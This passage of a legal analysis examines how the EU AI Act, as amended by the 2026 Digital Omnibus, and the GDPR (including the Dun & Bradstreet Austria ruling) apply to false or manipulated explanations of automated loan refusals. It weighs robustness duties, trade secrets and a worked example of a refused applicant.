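The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the sections of the AI Act that contain Articles 12, 13 and 15. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Cars are subject to separate vehicle legislation, to which the EU is to add similar requirements.

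Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments did not change it. It therefore applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But an applicant who invoked it today would face two objections, both based on interpretations of the text.

A bank could argue that no loan model is legally "high-risk" yet, because the rule that classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk has been postponed. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

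The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. For high-risk systems that entered service before the postponed date of December 2027, which include every loan model in use today, "this Regulation" applies only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, the rule also exempts the deployers of these models from Article 86, possibly for years. The applicant's best answer is that the European Parliament and Council explain the grace period as a way to let existing systems be sold without new requirements or certification, which has little to do with a person's right to an explanation. However, the article makes no exception for that right.

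### Whether Article 15 covers an explainer

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article does not yet apply to loan models, so the interpretations that follow are arguments rather than settled law.

The Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, and a written explanation is arguably content. The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions and advertising. If a firm sells a loan model "with reasons for every decision", giving reasons is part of that purpose, so an attacker who falsifies the reasons impairs the system's performance even if every decision stays correct.

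However, Article 13 refers to information that explains a system's output, which suggests that the explanation is separate from the output. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the robustness and cybersecurity requirements as calling for resilience against disruptions of performance. If performance means only making accurate predictions, an attack that changes explanations but not predictions does not disrupt it.

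The list of attacks in Article 15(5) only partly covers attacks on explanations. It includes inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, but the networks that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked still labelled their images correctly. It also includes poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components, so it would cover some of the backdoors that change explanations. It does not mention SHAP's reference data. But the list is not exhaustive, and the article's general wording about outputs could cover what the list omits.

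The broader reading is more convincing when the provider sells the explainer as part of the system. If the bank adds SHAP itself, the explainer may not belong to the provider's system, and Article 15 imposes no duty on the bank as a deployer. The developers of the SHAP library also have few obligations. Under the amended Article 25(4), component suppliers must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it needs, but free open-source tools are exempt, and LIME and SHAP are open source.

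The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, may fit explainers better because it requires manufacturers to protect data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets this law's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The law could help protect an explainer inside such a product against altered settings or replaced reference data. It would not help against an edited image, because the attacker changes neither the program nor its settings.

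### A provider who misleads on purpose

Article 15(5) does not cover a provider who builds a misleading explainer, because the provider is not an unauthorised third party in its own system. The rest of the article offers little more help. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, but this may not reveal a manipulated explanation. Heo and colleagues removed race and sex from an explanation with barely any effect on accuracy. The article also requires resilience to errors and faults, which do not include deliberate deception.

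Such a provider would more clearly breach Article 13, which requires correct instructions, if its instructions presented a rigged explainer as reliable. The Act also allows fines for giving authorities misleading information in reply to a request. Both rules can be enforced only if somebody discovers the deception, and neither entitles the applicant to a true explanation.

### Standards still in preparation

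Harmonised standards could settle whether a provider has to test its explainer against attacks. They turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. A provider who follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but following a draft doesn't create this presumption. The European Parliament and Council cited the delay in preparing the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so it is still undecided what providers will have to do about explanations.

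The Commission's original request to the standards bodies treats transparency, record-keeping and cybersecurity as separate subjects. The transparency work may therefore describe what an explanation should contain while the cybersecurity work protects only predictions. The drafters could avoid this gap by stating that the system to be secured includes any explainer supplied with it.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

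The GDPR already gives people an enforceable right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in a case about a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The operator refused the customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

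CK asked how the agency had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything further was a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the agency disclosed nothing more, so CK asked a court in Vienna to enforce the decision. The Vienna court noticed that the score the agency had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

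The Vienna court therefore asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to check that it was true. It pointed out that otherwise any company could supply false information and the right would be useless. Its expert had recommended giving her the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her verify this, the agency would also have had to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This comparison of many people's results resembles the search for contradictions that Le Merrer and Trédan proposed.

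The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the actual assessment differed from the one the agency disclosed, the agency must also explain the difference.

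The words "actually applied" seem to mean that an explanation needs faithfulness as well as integrity. A bank that ran LIME exactly as published could still fail to meet this requirement if the result misdescribed how its model produced the decision. This is an inference, since the court did not discuss LIME or any other explainer in its judgment. Slack and colleagues showed that a counterfactual can also mislead.

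The ruling does not give CK a right to verify the explanation herself. The judges combined the Vienna court's question about verification with its other questions, and their answer covers what the agency must explain and how clearly. They mention a right to check accuracy only for the personal data used in the decision.

### Weighing trade secrets

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. Disclosure can be full or partial, but the company's concerns must not lead to a refusal of all information. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would endanger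 a trade secret, because a national law cannot fix the result of this weighing in advance.

An authority that receives a secret model can examine it as an auditor under a confidentiality agreement would. This is a more thorough check than an applicant can make with an ExpProof file. The GDPR entitles the authority to all the information it needs for its tasks and binds its staff to secrecy. But the company still selects what it hands over, and the authority's findings are useless if the model it examines is not the one in use. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority should also check that the company's information is accurate. The ruling's only answer was that the authority must weigh the interests.

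The main advantage for an applicant who checks for herself is speed. Her computer can verify an ExpProof file almost at once, while CK waited more than five years from the Austrian decision of 2019 to the ruling, which then sent her case back to Vienna. But CK could start her complaint without the agency's cooperation, while ExpProof works only if the company adopts it, which the ruling does not require.

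### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an outside firm's model to refuse an applicant automatically. She asks why. The true reason is her low income, but the letter she receives gives a short employment history as the reason.

If an outsider changed the letter, the bank may have breached the GDPR's duty to keep personal data secure. An explanation of her refusal is very probably personal data, since it is about her, and the GDPR counts unlawful alteration as a data breach. A successful attack does not prove that the bank's precautions were inadequate, but the bank still owes her a correct explanation. From December 2027, the outside firm could also be in breach of Article 15 of the AI Act if that article covers explanations and the intruder exploited a weakness in the firm's system. Article 15 would probably not apply if the weakness was in the bank's own letter software.

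If the bank itself changed the letter, security law is largely irrelevant, because nobody broke in. The bank breached the applicant's right under the GDPR to an explanation of the procedure actually applied. If an employee had made the decision using the model's score, the applicant would have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, whose start date is uncertain. That article does not expressly require the explanation to be true, but a false reason can hardly be a "meaningful" one.

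A bank that fairwashes its decisions breaches the same GDPR duty as one that invents a reason, but the applicant is much less likely to notice. In CK's case, the refusal visibly contradicted a good score. An applicant who receives a plausible letter about employment history sees no such contradiction, and would have to persuade an authority to investigate without being able to show that anything was wrong.
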